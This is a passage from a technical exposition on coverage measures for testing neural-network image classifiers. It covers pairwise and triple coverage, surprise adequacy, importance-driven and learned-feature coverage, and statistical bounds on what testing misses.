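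With a fixed number of tests, finer classes also leave fewer tests for each. If a tester divides 1,000 tests evenly among ten classes of images, each class gets 100. If all 100 pass, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the network fails on less than about 3 percent of the images in that class. With 1,000 classes, each gets only one test, and a network that fails on half the images in a class still has an even chance of passing it.

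Finer classes can still be better at finding faults. Suppose white trucks in snow make up 1 percent of the images in one of the ten coarse cells, and the network misses all of them. The 100 random tests in that cell have a 63 percent chance of including at least one such truck. If the finer division happens to give white trucks in snow their own cell, one test there is certain to find the fault. If it splits the images by road type or pedestrians' clothing instead, the chance is likely to stay near 63 percent. Hamlet and Taylor likewise found that classes help when they concentrate the failures, which is a reason to base classes on conditions that engineers already suspect of causing trouble.

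Believed equivalence adds detail only after a contradiction, but the number of classes still grew large in the lane-keeping experiment because each cut applies to the whole grid. Cutting one interval of lateral velocity splits every cell in that interval, so a single contradiction can add 22 × 18 × 15 × 16 × 3 = 285,120 cells. If the program had split only the cell with the contradiction, its 109 cuts would have produced 110 cells, though it would probably have needed more cuts because each would have fixed only one cell. The tester would also have lost the grid, and with it pairwise coverage, which is easiest to define when every condition applies to every input.

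## Covering every pair or triple of conditions instead

With fifty two-valued conditions, a tester needs at least 2^50 images to fill every cell, but nine images are enough to show every pair of values together at least once. In 2018 Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka proposed counting pairs or triples of values instead of cells, a measure they called k-projection coverage. Testers of ordinary software and hardware already used this idea in combinatorial testing, where it is called k-way coverage. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka acknowledged that the goal is weaker, writing that since covering every cell is infeasible, one may "degrade the confidence" by asking only about pairs or triples.

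### From single values to whole cells

The tester first picks a small number k. An item is then a choice of k conditions with one value for each, such as "snow and night" for k = 2 or "snow, night and motorway" for k = 3. An image covers the item if it has those values, whatever its other conditions are. If there are n conditions with v values each, and every combination can occur, then

k-projection coverage = (items that at least one image covers) / (C(n, k) × v^k)

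where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conditions from n.

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues give an example with three conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), road surface (stone, mud, tarmac) and the course of the road (straight, curvy). There are 9 pairs of weather and surface, 6 of weather and course, and 6 of surface and course, for a total of 21. One image of a straight stone road in the sun and one of a curvy tarmac road in the rain cover three pairs each, so coverage is 6/21, or 29 percent. A third image, of a curvy mud road under clouds, adds three new pairs and raises coverage to 43 percent. The same three images cover only 3 of the 18 combinations of all three conditions, or 17 percent.

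The choice of k sets how strict the measure is. For k = 1, every value only has to appear in some image. For k = n, an item is a whole cell, so the measure equals full cell coverage. The six data points that covered 11 percent of the 27 cells fall into three cells, which differ from each other in every condition, so together they include all nine values. Their coverage is 100 percent for k = 1, 33 percent for k = 2 and 11 percent for k = 3.

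Testers can also require more than one image per item. They give each value a whole-number weight, and the number of images an item needs is the product of its values' weights. (The definition also allows the sum or the largest of the weights.) Images beyond the required number do not count. Suppose every value in the example has weight 2. A single value then needs two images, a pair four and a triple eight. The three occupied cells hold three, two and one data points, so coverage is 15/18, or 83 percent, for single values (k = 1), 18/108, or 17 percent, for pairs, and 6/216, or 3 percent, for triples. Giving a value a weight of 0 removes it from the count.

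Rules about impossible combinations shorten the list less than one might expect, because an item stays on the list if any permitted cell contains it. The expert's rule that excluded 6 of the 27 cells excludes only 2 of the 27 pairs. However, several rules together can exclude a pair that none of them mentions. If snow requires a temperature below 5 °C and the desert test track never gets that cold, no image can show snow on the desert track.

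To find the denominator, the tester must check whether each item appears in at least one permitted cell. Each check is an instance of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Satisfiability is NP-hard in the worst case, but existing programs solve most practical instances quickly. Twenty three-valued conditions require 1,710 such checks for pairs. Full coverage requires counting the permitted cells, which is a much harder kind of problem.

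### How few images are enough

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka use an example of 20 conditions, each with three possible values, to show how much shorter the list becomes. They give the number of triples as 10,260, but it should be 30,780, because there are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions and 27 combinations of values for each choice.

| Values in an item | Items to cover | Items one image covers | Images needed for 100 percent |
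|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 190 | 11 to 21 |
| 3 | 30,780 | 1,140 | 33 to 85 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 1 | 3,486,784,401 |

For a fixed k, the number of images needed grows only polynomially with the number of conditions. The proof is simple: the tester never needs more than one image per item, or, with weights, more than

C(n, k) × v^k × w^k

images, where w is the largest weight. Going from twenty to forty three-valued conditions multiplies the number of pairs by about four, while the number of cells is squared.

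Even this bound is far too high, because each image covers 190 pairs at once, one for every two conditions. Mathematicians have studied the smallest possible test sets as covering arrays, which are tables with a row for each test and a column for each condition, in which any k columns contain every combination of values. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, lists one with 21 rows that covers all pairs for 54 three-valued conditions. A tester with twenty such conditions can use any twenty of its columns, so 21 tests are enough. Five three-valued conditions need 11 rows, so twenty need at least 11. The range for triples in the table also follows from arrays and constructions that Colbourn describes.

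Nine images can cover all pairs of fifty conditions if each condition has two values, and the construction is short enough to check by hand. In the first image, every condition has its first value. Each condition then takes its second value in exactly five of the other eight images, with a different set of five for each condition. There are 56 ways to choose five images out of eight, which is enough for fifty conditions.

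The images cover all four combinations of any two conditions, such as snow and night. The first image shows neither. Two sets of five out of eight images must overlap, so some image shows both. The sets are the same size but not identical, so one image shows snow by day and another shows a clear night.

The number of images needed to cover every pair grows so slowly that eighteen are enough for 24,310 conditions, the most that the program described in SageMath's *Covering arrays* can handle. Covering triples takes somewhat more images. Repeatedly applying a construction that doubles the number of columns gives 34 images that cover all 156,800 three-way combinations of values for fifty two-valued conditions.

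The exact minimum is known systematically only for pairs of two-valued conditions and for arrays that contain every combination exactly once, plus some individual cases (Grömping, 2026, *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*). Colbourn's standard list of the best known sizes went offline in 2025 after he retired, though copies survive. This matters little to someone who tests images, since the difference between 11 and 21 pictures is small.

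Impossible combinations matter more. A row of a covering array may combine snow with a temperature of 25 °C, and if the tester deletes that row, the array may lose other pairs that appear only there. In the worst case, covering every possible pair takes as many images as covering every possible cell. This happens with the fifty conditions "more than 1 mm of rain an hour", "more than 2 mm" and so on, which have only 51 possible cells. To show "more than 20 mm" together with "not more than 21 mm", the tester needs an image from one particular cell. The same is true of every two neighbouring thresholds, and the two ends of the scale need an image each, so the tester needs all 51 images.

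### Choosing the next image

Developers usually have some images already and want to add as few as possible. This is easy for k = 1, because each new image can include a missing value for every condition that still has one. The number of new images needed is then the number of values missing from the worst-covered condition.

For triples, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single new image can raise coverage by a given amount. They show that a fast method would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. It asks whether a formula made of clauses such as "x or not y or z" can be true, where every clause must hold. The proof works as follows:

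1. Each variable becomes a condition with the values true, false and "irrelevant", the last with weight 0.
2. For every clause, the existing data set contains one image whose three relevant values break the clause.
3. A new image can add a new triple for every choice of three conditions only if it repeats none of these, which means that it satisfies every clause.

The proof relies on weights of 0, so it does not settle the case where all values have equal weight. In 2018 the paper described the corresponding question about plain pairs as still open.

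Their program chooses each new image with a commercial solver for 0-1 integer programming, in which every variable must be 0 or 1. Each value of each condition has a variable, and exactly one of these per condition must be 1. Each uncovered item also has a variable, which can be 1 only if the new image has all k of the item's values. The solver maximises the number of newly covered items, and the program repeats this until every item is covered. Because it adds one image at a time, it may end up with more images than necessary.

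### Eleven images of a simulated road

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka tried this on a detector for vehicles ahead, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A plug-in sets up each scene and takes a picture from the simulated car, and a second network can make the picture look more realistic. Their published example has one condition with three values, weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), and five with two:

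- whether the lane is straight or curvy
- whether there are one or two lanes on the car's side
- whether the car is in the first or the second lane
- whether there is a vehicle ahead
- whether there is an oncoming vehicle

Weather has three values and the other five conditions have two each, which makes 3 × 2^5 = 96 cells. A car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, which rules out 24 cells and leaves 72. There are 70 pairs of values, 30 with weather and 40 without. The same rule excludes one pair, leaving 69.

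The program added six images to the existing five. Together, the eleven images cover all 69 pairs, but they can fill at most 11 of the 72 cells, or 15 percent.

The published tables, which list the pairs each image covers, imply that no image shows a bend on a single-lane road under a cloudy sky. The set does contain a cloudy bend, a cloudy single-lane road and a single-lane bend, but each is in a different image. A detector that fails on every cloudy single-lane bend, an ordinary scene, could therefore pass all eleven tests.

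### What a full score can miss

Three two-valued conditions are enough to produce the same gap. These four images cover all 12 pairs:

- clear weather, day, city
- clear weather, night, motorway
- snow, day, motorway
- snow, night, city

They never combine snow, night and a motorway, so a network that fails only there would pass. Covering all triples would close this gap, but a network that fails only on a particular combination of four conditions could still pass. For any t two-valued conditions, a set of N images contains at most a fraction N/2^t of the possible combinations. The nine images that cover all pairs of fifty conditions contain at most 28 percent of the combinations of any five conditions and less than 1 percent of the combinations of any ten.

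A covered pair may still cause failures, because the tester has seen it in only one or two images. Weights can help by requiring more images of each pair. If every value has weight 10, every pair needs 100 images, and the tester can get them by repeating the nine-image scheme 100 times with new pictures, which takes only 900 images in total. What the tester can learn about the error rate still depends on how they chose the images.

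Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues suggest that developers could use pair coverage to discount a performance figure, such as accuracy, for scenarios missing from the test set. Multiplying an accuracy of 95 percent by a coverage of 80 percent, for example, would give 76 percent. The result has no clear meaning as an estimate, because the missing pairs might appear in half of all real images or one in a million, and the network might classify all of those images correctly or none.

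A failure on one of these images is harder to interpret than a failure in a test with one class at a time. With twenty conditions, the image contains 190 pairs, and the cause could be any of them, a larger combination, or something not on the list. To find the cause, the tester needs further images that change one condition at a time.

### Do failures depend on only a few conditions?

The usual argument for stopping at pairs or triples comes from failures in ordinary software. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied bug reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and counted how many conditions had to combine to trigger each failure. Most failures needed only one or two, few needed more than four, and none needed more than six.

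Covering every pair or triple of conditions makes sense for ordinary programs, where errors are often in branches that depend on a few variables. Suppose a brake program fails whenever the speed is above 80 km/h and the road is icy. Any test that combines those two conditions will fail, whatever the visibility, so a test set that covers every pair of conditions is certain to find the error.

That argument rests on two assumptions that don't transfer easily to neural networks. The first is that a harmful combination causes a failure every time it occurs. This is rarely true for an image classifier, since two pictures from the same cell often get different results. The second is that only a few conditions are involved in a failure. But a network adds up many signals, and many slight disadvantages can combine into an error that no two or three of them would cause.

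A made-up detector shows how misleading pair coverage can then become. Suppose there are fifty conditions, each with a usual and an unusual value, and the detector fails whenever six or more are unusual at once. Here are two test sets, both with 100 percent pair coverage:

- The first has 1,225 images, one for every two conditions. In each image those two are unusual and the other 48 are usual. The detector passes every test.
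- The second is the nine-image scheme, with the usual values in the first image. The other eight contain about 31 unusual values on average, so the detector fails nearly all of them.

One tester would conclude that the detector is excellent and the other that it is useless. If each unusual value appears independently in one image in 100, the detector fails on about one image in 92,000. A camera that takes ten images a second would record such an image about every two and a half hours, which could be a serious problem, but neither score reflects that rate.

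Real networks may not behave like this one. Some failures probably do depend on two or three conditions, such as the white truck in heavy snow, and pair or triple coverage can look for them with relatively few tests. But that case involves the colour of the truck, which was not on the experts' original list. The NIST figures are evidence about conditions that programmers wrote into their code. For a network, people describe the conditions from outside, and a failure may depend on something they left out.

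### When the test set no longer resembles the road

Wiesbrock and Großmann studied how combinatorial selection affects measured performance. They used CenterNet, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs, and COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They described the photographs by four conditions (person, vehicle, outdoor and accessory) and selected test sets that covered all pairs, all triples or all combinations of four. For comparison, they drew test sets at random. All the sets were the same size, and they repeated the selection several times.

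The stricter the coverage requirement, the less the selected photographs resembled the data the developers had used. Wiesbrock and Großmann conclude that this kind of testing will never reproduce the developers' quality figures. This is because covering every combination pushes the selection towards equal numbers of each, while combinations occur very unevenly in real scenes.

Suppose a network fails on 1 percent of images without snow and 40 percent of images with snow, and snow appears in 2 percent of real images. Its error rate would be about 1.8 percent on real images, but 20.5 percent on a test set where half the images have snow.

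A second experiment, on the pedestrian data set PETA, points to the same cause. The network's developers reported an accuracy of about 95.5 percent. A test set selected as if all combinations were equally likely gave a clearly different figure. The results came much closer to the reported accuracy when the selection matched how common each value was, and closer still when it also reflected which values tend to occur together. These test sets came from the network's training data, so the experiment shows how selection distorts measured accuracy but not how well the network handles new images.

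This is a strong argument against estimating accuracy from a covering array, but testers can still use one to look for faults, because when they hunt for rare combinations they want a set that differs from everyday traffic. Doing both requires either two test sets or weighting each result by how common its scene is.

### Pairs of neurons

The same shortcut works for activation patterns. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues treat each neuron in a layer near the output as a condition with two values, on and off, and ask for every combination within each group of k neurons. For a layer of c neurons,

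neuron k-activation = (on/off combinations that at least one image produces) / (C(c, k) × 2^k)

A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 complete on/off patterns, but only 130,560 items to cover for pairs (32,640 pairs × 4 combinations) and about 22 million for triples. For k = 1 there are 512 items, because every neuron has to be off for some image and on for another. Ordinary neuron coverage requires only that each neuron be on for some image.

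Counting pairs can remove some impossible items too. In the example with a two-pixel camera and three neurons, one of the 8 complete patterns never occurs, but all 12 pairs do. Four images are enough to cover the pairs: one with every neuron off and three, each with only a different two neurons on.

Some other items are still impossible to cover. A single dead neuron in the layer of 256 makes 510 pairs unreachable, because it can never be on with either state of the other 255 neurons. Full coverage is also impossible if one neuron turns on only when another is on. In theory, twelve suitable images could cover all 130,560 pairs. But testers cannot set neurons the way they set the weather in a simulator, so they have to search for images that produce the right patterns.

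The paper defines this measure but doesn't test whether a higher score leads to finding more faults. The poor results of other neuron-based measures are a reason for caution. Like them, this measure doesn't show the tester what to photograph next, whereas a missing pair of conditions such as "snow and night" does.

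## Coverage relative to training data and learned features

Experts can leave out a condition that matters, such as the colour of a truck, so several research groups draw their list of items to cover from data instead. Some use the network's responses to its training images, and others use features that a second network learned from those images.

### Surprise coverage

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, assume that a network is more likely to fail on images unlike its training images. They want a test set to contain images at every degree of unfamiliarity, from near-copies of training images to very strange ones. For each image, they record the outputs of all neurons in a chosen layer (the activation trace) and compare this trace with those of the training images.

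For a classifier, their distance-based version has four steps:

1. Run the new image through the network and note the label, for example "car".
2. Among the training images that the network labels "car", find the one with the nearest trace. Call the distance a.
3. From that training image, find the nearest trace with any other label. Call the distance b.
4. The surprise of the new image is a / b.

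A surprise above 1 means that the new image is further from the nearest training image of a car than that training image is from the nearest one of something else. A second version estimates how densely the training traces fill the space around the new image's trace. It also works for networks that output a steering angle and so have no class labels to compare.

The tester then divides the range from 0 to a chosen limit into n equal segments:

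surprise coverage = (segments that contain the surprise of at least one test image) / n

If the upper limit is 2 and the range is divided into 1,000 segments, an image with a = 3 and b = 4 has a surprise of 0.75 and fills the 375th segment. Each image can fill only one segment, so full coverage takes at least 1,000 images, a number most testers could manage.

Full coverage would mean that every segment of the surprise range, up to the limit, contains at least one test, but the tests need not differ in any other way. In principle, 1,000 increasingly distorted pictures of a single digit could fill every segment. A truck in fog and a cyclist behind a fence may have the same surprise value, and testing either one then counts as covering both, although there is no reason to expect the network to treat them alike.

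In experiments by Kim, Feldt and Yoo, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 46.0 percent of the segments. Adding 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five attacks raised this to 72.3 percent. On CIFAR-10, coverage rose from 66.2 to 84.1 percent. They did not test the effect of adding 5,000 ordinary images instead, so part of the increase may come simply from having more images, as Chen and colleagues found for multisection coverage.

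Surprise does carry some information about individual images, since the networks were less accurate on the more surprising ones. It also helped a little with retraining. When the researchers retrained networks on 100 altered images, drawing them from the full range of surprise gave the best result in 13 of 23 set-ups. In one of these, accuracy on adversarial digits was 28.7 percent, compared with 15.6 percent after retraining on images from the least surprising quarter of the range. (The paper calls this an increase of 77.5 percent, but the two figures give 84.)

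Surprise also depends on chance variation in training. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained the same MNIST network 100 times and checked how well surprise separated ordinary digits from altered ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The distance-based version of surprise averaged 0.97 for adversarial examples and 0.84 for realistic changes such as different contrast. The density-based version averaged 0.92 for adversarial examples, but individual networks ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. These figures measure how well surprise detects unusual images, not coverage, but surprise coverage is calculated from the same surprise values.

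*Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Sankaran and colleagues, 2019) also locates test images among the features that the classifier has learned. It measures the share of each label's images that lie close to the centre of the label's group and the share that lie near the boundary with another label. The paper's ideal test set has few central images and many near the boundaries. VGG-19 and ResNet-20 lost more than 70 percent of their accuracy on test sets of this kind. A drop is expected, because images near a boundary are by definition the ones the network is unsure about.

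### Combinations of the most important neurons

Pair coverage makes activation patterns manageable by looking at small groups of neurons throughout a layer. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, instead pick one small group and look at all its combinations. They choose the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions:

1. Choose a layer, normally the last one before the output.
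2. For each training image, take the score of the network's answer and pass it backwards through the layers. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to its contribution, which is its output times the weight of the connection. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron that holds 8 points, they receive 6 and 2.
3. Add up the points over all training images and keep the m neurons with the most.
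4. Sort each of these neurons' outputs on the training images into clusters of similar values. A formula for how well the clusters separate determines how many there are.
5. List every combination that takes one cluster from each neuron. A test image covers the combination whose cluster centres are closest to its own outputs.

Importance-driven coverage is the fraction of cluster combinations that the tests cover. With two clusters per neuron, six neurons make 64 combinations and twelve make 4,096. Using all 84 neurons in the chosen layer of LeNet-5 would make 1.9 × 10^25, so the method is feasible only because it leaves out most of the layer's neurons.

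Full coverage would require the tests to produce every combination for the chosen neurons. Some combinations may be impossible, for example if two of the neurons are always high together, but the procedure still counts them in the denominator.

Gerasimou and colleagues added noise to the pixels that mattered most for the decision and, separately, to the same number of random pixels. For LeNet-4 with six neurons, the test set covered 65.8 percent of combinations after they added noise to the relevant pixels and 64.2 percent after they added it to random pixels. With ten neurons, the figures were 18.1 and 16.9 percent. Noise in the relevant pixels raised coverage more in every network they tried, but for LeNet-4 with six neurons the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs.

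Another of their comparisons suggests that the measure, like the older ones, mostly responds to unusual images. The original test set covered 58.8 percent of LeNet-4's combinations with six neurons. Adding noisy images raised coverage to 62.0 percent, and adding adversarial examples from the C&W attack instead raised it to 62.8 percent. The noisy images therefore produced four fifths of the increase that the C&W images did, even though the networks classified 97.4 percent of them correctly on average. FGSM images, which differ more from the originals, raised coverage to 65.6 percent.

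### Images that no camera would produce

A tester can raise coverage by changing images pixel by pixel into pictures that will never occur on a road. Kim, Feldt and Yoo's experiments included Dave-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. Adding 700 pictures with black rectangles pasted into them to its test set raised surprise coverage from 30 to 42 percent and boundary coverage from 0.5 to 5.3 percent. On CIFAR-10, adding 1,000 images from a single attack raised boundary coverage from 7.3 to 24.0 percent.

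In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola (2023) examined the images that three test generators (DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic) make for networks that recognize handwritten digits and house numbers. Dola used two generative models, which learn what images in a data set look like, to check whether the generated images were valid. Dola concludes that pixel-level methods waste testing time on invalid images and that these images inflate coverage. However, the generative models also reject some valid images and accept some invalid ones.

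Many researchers assume that real photographs lie on a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of possible pixel values. "Valid" images are the ones on this surface. The manifold is like a rolled-up sheet of paper, which sits in three-dimensional space even though two numbers locate any point on it. Most points in the space around the sheet are not on it, and changing an image's pixels one by one easily moves the image off the manifold.

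Invalid images can still be useful for testing against attackers, who can submit any pixels. But a measure that counts them shows little about how thoroughly the tests cover ordinary driving.

### Combinations of learned features

One remedy is to measure coverage on the surface itself. Researchers usually do this with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. The decoder can rebuild images well only if the list captures the main ways they differ, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes.

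Byun and Rayadurgam suggested using these numbers for coverage in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020). They wanted to count only small combinations, to keep the work manageable, and wrote that the method's effectiveness still needed rigorous study. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, carried out such a study with whole cells instead. They divide each of the d numbers into k ranges that hold equal shares of the training images, and define

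manifold combination coverage = (cells that contain at least one test image) / k^d

This measure applies full cell coverage to learned features instead of the experts' conditions. Its score does not depend on the network under test, so retraining the classifier does not change it.

With d = 7, there are 78,125 cells when k = 5 and 279,936 when k = 6. The 60,000 MNIST training images could fill at most 77 percent of the cells when k = 5. A test set with full coverage would therefore contain combinations of features that the training set lacks, if such images exist. Byun and colleagues do not aim for 100 percent coverage, which they call rarely feasible for measures that are harder to satisfy than neuron coverage.

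The experiment used nine networks, three on each of three data sets. Images were taken in random order from a large pool, and each was kept only if it raised coverage. The table gives the percentage of selected images on which the networks failed, with each feature divided into six ranges.

| Data set | Random selection | Learned features | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.0 to 11.5 | 7.1 to 7.7 | 20.7 to 26.6 |
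| CIFAR-10 | about 11 | 11.2 to 11.6 | 10.9 to 17.8 |
| Steering | 16.0 to 17.4 | 40.0 to 65.0 | not applicable |

(For one CIFAR-10 network the paper prints 1.1 percent under random selection, apparently a slip for 11.)

Selecting by learned features found fewer failures than random selection on MNIST, about the same number on CIFAR-10, and two to four times as many on the steering task. The steering pool came from different circumstances than the training data, so it probably contained more kinds of unfamiliar images to select. The method also corrected some of the pool's imbalance. On a scale where 1 means the selected steering angles are distributed as in the training data, its selection scored about 0.80 with five ranges per feature, compared with 0.64 for random selection.

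A simpler method, choosing the images a network was least certain about, found more failures than either of them. In tests by Byun and colleagues, networks failed on 31 to 41 percent of the images chosen this way on MNIST and 56 to 78 percent on the steering task. Combining this method with learned-feature coverage lowered the share of failures among the chosen images for every network. But a tester can only rank images already in the pool, and the ranking does not show what the pool lacks.

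Dola proposes input distribution coverage, which returns to small combinations and adds a check for invalid images. (The literature abbreviates both this and importance-driven coverage as IDC.) It works as follows:

1. A filter discards test images that do not resemble the training data.
2. An encoder turns the remaining images into lists of numbers, and the tester drops the numbers that carry only noise.
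3. The tester divides each remaining number into ranges and counts combinations of, for example, three ranges.
4. The denominator leaves out combinations that lie too far from where nearly all the data falls.

Ten features with 20 ranges each give about 10^13 whole cells but at most 960,000 triples, and each image covers 120 of those triples. Full coverage means that every plausible triple appears in at least one image that passed the filter. If all 8,000 triples for some set of three features are plausible, full coverage takes at least 8,000 images.

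To check whether the score reflects variety and not just quantity, Dola added a few images with new features to a test set and compared the effect with that of adding many images without new features. Dola concludes that the score is more sensitive to the variety of features than the older measures are. Dola also built CIT4DNN, a generator that reaches 100 percent coverage by choosing combinations from a covering array and decoding them into images. With a generator like this, reaching full coverage depends mainly on computing time, though someone still has to make sure that the images have the right labels.

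### Blind spots shared with the training data

If the training images contain no snow, an autoencoder trained on them is unlikely to learn a feature for it, and all the ranges come from roads without snow. A tester could then reach 100 percent coverage without any snowy pictures, even though the classifier is especially likely to fail on snow because its training data had none.

Adding a snowy picture to the tests may not raise coverage. In the method of Byun and colleagues, the encoder assigns every image to some cell, which another test may already have filled. In Dola's method, the filter may discard the picture as invalid, because it cannot distinguish an image that no camera would produce from one that is merely missing from the training data. Surprise coverage is less vulnerable, since a snowy picture should at least get a high surprise score. However, a picture whose surprise exceeds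 the limit does not count, and a tester cannot learn from an empty segment that snow is missing.

The steering experiment is the best evidence for the defence. Learned features picked out many failures in a pool that differed visibly from the training data, so they have some use outside that data. But those images were already in the pool, and if it had contained no unfamiliar scenes, the score would not have shown that they were missing.

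Dola's generator can also target rare images by decoding points from the outer edge of the distribution, for instance those outside its central 97 percent but inside its central 99 percent. This may help produce unusual combinations of familiar features, but it is unlikely to produce snow if the decoder has never learned to generate it.

Training the autoencoder on different data from the classifier may be a more promising answer. Byun and colleagues define their ranges by a reference set and give the training data only as an example of one. A car maker could use photographs from many countries and seasons, which might expose gaps in the classifier's training set. Coverage would then be relative to this larger collection, and would still be limited by whatever the collection leaves out.

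### Limits, layers and bins

Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose the layer, the number of segments and the upper limit on surprise by hand. For the density-based version, the limit was 2,000 on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10, and 150 and 5 for two steering networks. They argue that a limit is necessary because an image can be arbitrarily surprising, and very surprising images may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. If no relevant image had a surprise above 1, a limit of 2 would keep coverage below about 50 percent however many relevant images the tester used.

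Identical settings do not make scores comparable either. With 1,000 segments and a limit of 2, the MNIST test images covered 46.0 percent of the segments for the network of Kim, Feldt and Yoo, but 86.2, 61.5 and 54.9 percent for the three LeNet networks of Gerasimou and colleagues. Gerasimou and colleagues also report that adding FGSM images to the test set of LeNet-1 lowered distance-based surprise coverage from 86.2 to 85.3 percent. Coverage should not fall, because an extra image cannot empty a segment, so the calculation or the table may contain an error.

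Gerasimou and colleagues reply that, in importance-driven coverage, the data determine the number of clusters and engineers can set the number of neurons to suit their budget. The score still depends heavily on the choice of layer. With four neurons, the same test images covered 33.9 percent of combinations in the first layer of LeNet-4 and 86.0 percent in the last hidden layer. Gerasimou and colleagues recommend a layer near the output because its neurons respond to more meaningful features. This is reasonable, but a developer who wanted a high score would also choose such a layer.

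Standard benchmarks would make these options easier to judge. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and calls for standardized evaluation because their experiments vary so much. It also lists as an open challenge how structural coverage, which depends on a network's internal activity, relates to the goals of testing. An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), called for more research on whether surprise measures capture the boundaries of a network's behaviour.

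### Features without names

A missing pair of learned features is harder to act on than a missing pair of named conditions such as "snow and night". An engineer might learn only that no image has its third number in the second range and its fifth number in the fourth range. The engineer also cannot easily check whether the learned features include everything that matters for safety. An autoencoder is usually trained to reproduce pixels, so a large cloud may influence its features more than a distant pedestrian does.

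Byun and colleagues suggest decoding the empty cells to see what the test set is missing. They demonstrated this on MNIST with two learned features, each divided into ten ranges, and a small test set from which they deliberately omitted the digits 2 and 6. The tests filled 34 of the 100 cells. Some of the empty cells decoded into 2s and 6s, and another into a 0 written in a style that the test set lacked.

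This works well for digits, which anyone can recognise. With 78,125 cells of street scenes, an engineer could look at only a sample, and each picture would show one member of a cell without showing what its members have in common. The decoder also produces a picture for any list of numbers, so a blur may mean either that the cell is impossible or that the decoder is bad at drawing that kind of scene.

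Decoded pictures could still help engineers extend a list of ordinary conditions. For example, if the pictures decoded from several empty cells showed white trucks, the engineers could add vehicle colour as a condition and collect real photographs for it.

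## Estimating what incomplete testing has missed

Statistical methods can estimate how often the untested items appear in use, which a coverage score does not show. A typical result is that untested items account for at most 0.1 percent of real images, with 95 percent confidence. To get such a result, the tester has to draw images at random from the scenes where the classifier will be used, instead of choosing them.

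### What a test without errors proves

Suppose a random image belongs to a certain class with probability p. It then misses the class with probability 1 − p, and n independent images all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If a class makes up one image in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 images misses it 37 percent of the time and a sample of 3,000 misses it 5 percent of the time.

The same formula works for errors if the "class" consists of all images that the network gets wrong. Suppose a network classifies 3,000 random images without an error. If its error rate were 0.1 percent or more, this would happen at most 5 percent of the time, so the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. For n random images without an error, the bound is about 3/n. Bounding the error rate at one in a million therefore requires about 3 million images without an error. A 95 percent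 chance of seeing a class that makes up one image in a million also requires about 3 million images.

The 95 percent describes the testing procedure, not the particular network. If a company tested 1,000 networks that all had an error rate of 0.1 percent, about 50 of them would classify 3,000 images without an error.

A single error in 3,000 images raises the bound from 0.10 to 0.16 percent, and two errors raise it to 0.21 percent. Developers who repair the network after an error need a new random sample to claim the 0.10 percent bound, because they have adapted the network to the original 3,000 images.

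Good networks often fail a test that allows no errors. One with an error rate of 0.05 percent, half the permitted 0.1, gets through 3,000 images without a mistake only 22 percent of the time. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for tests that tolerate some errors. If p₀ is the permitted error rate and p the rate the developers expect, the test needs

n ≥ (z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

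images. The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of failing a good network and passing a bad one, and both are 1.645 for risks of 5 percent. With p₀ at 0.1 percent and p at 0.05 percent, n is about 31,500, and the network passes if it makes no more than about 22 errors. A fair chance for the good network thus costs ten times as many images.

### Counting the classes seen only once

A tester can also estimate from the sample itself how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate is

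probability that the next image belongs to an unseen class ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of classes that contain exactly one of the n images. Suppose 1,000 random street images fall into 200 cells, and 40 of these cells hold a single image. The estimated chance that the next image falls into a new cell is then 40/1,000, or 4 percent.

We can see why this works by removing one image from the sample and checking whether any of the other 999 falls in the same cell. For 40 of the 1,000 images, none does, so each of those 40 would have counted as new. The estimate has sampling error, and with counts like these it could easily be off by a percentage point.

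Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals belong to species they have not yet recorded. According to *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", Alan Turing developed it with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with the observation that software testers are discovering species too. In fuzzing, where a program generates huge numbers of random inputs, a species might be a line of code that an input runs or an error it triggers, and one input can belong to several species.

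To calculate a coverage percentage, the tester has to know the total number of items. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require this total, so it is useful when nobody can count the permitted cells. The estimate can be close to zero while thousands of cells are still empty, provided they are all very rare.

If no input has triggered an error, any error would be a new species. The chance that the next input triggers one is at most the chance of discovering any new species, so *Assurances in Software Testing* uses Good–Turing as an upper limit on the risk. When the images are correctly labelled, the 3/n bound is usually tighter. In the street example, it would be 0.3 percent after 1,000 images without an error, compared with 4 percent from Good–Turing. But Good–Turing works even when the tester doesn't know whether the network's answers are right, because it only requires sorting the images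 into cells.

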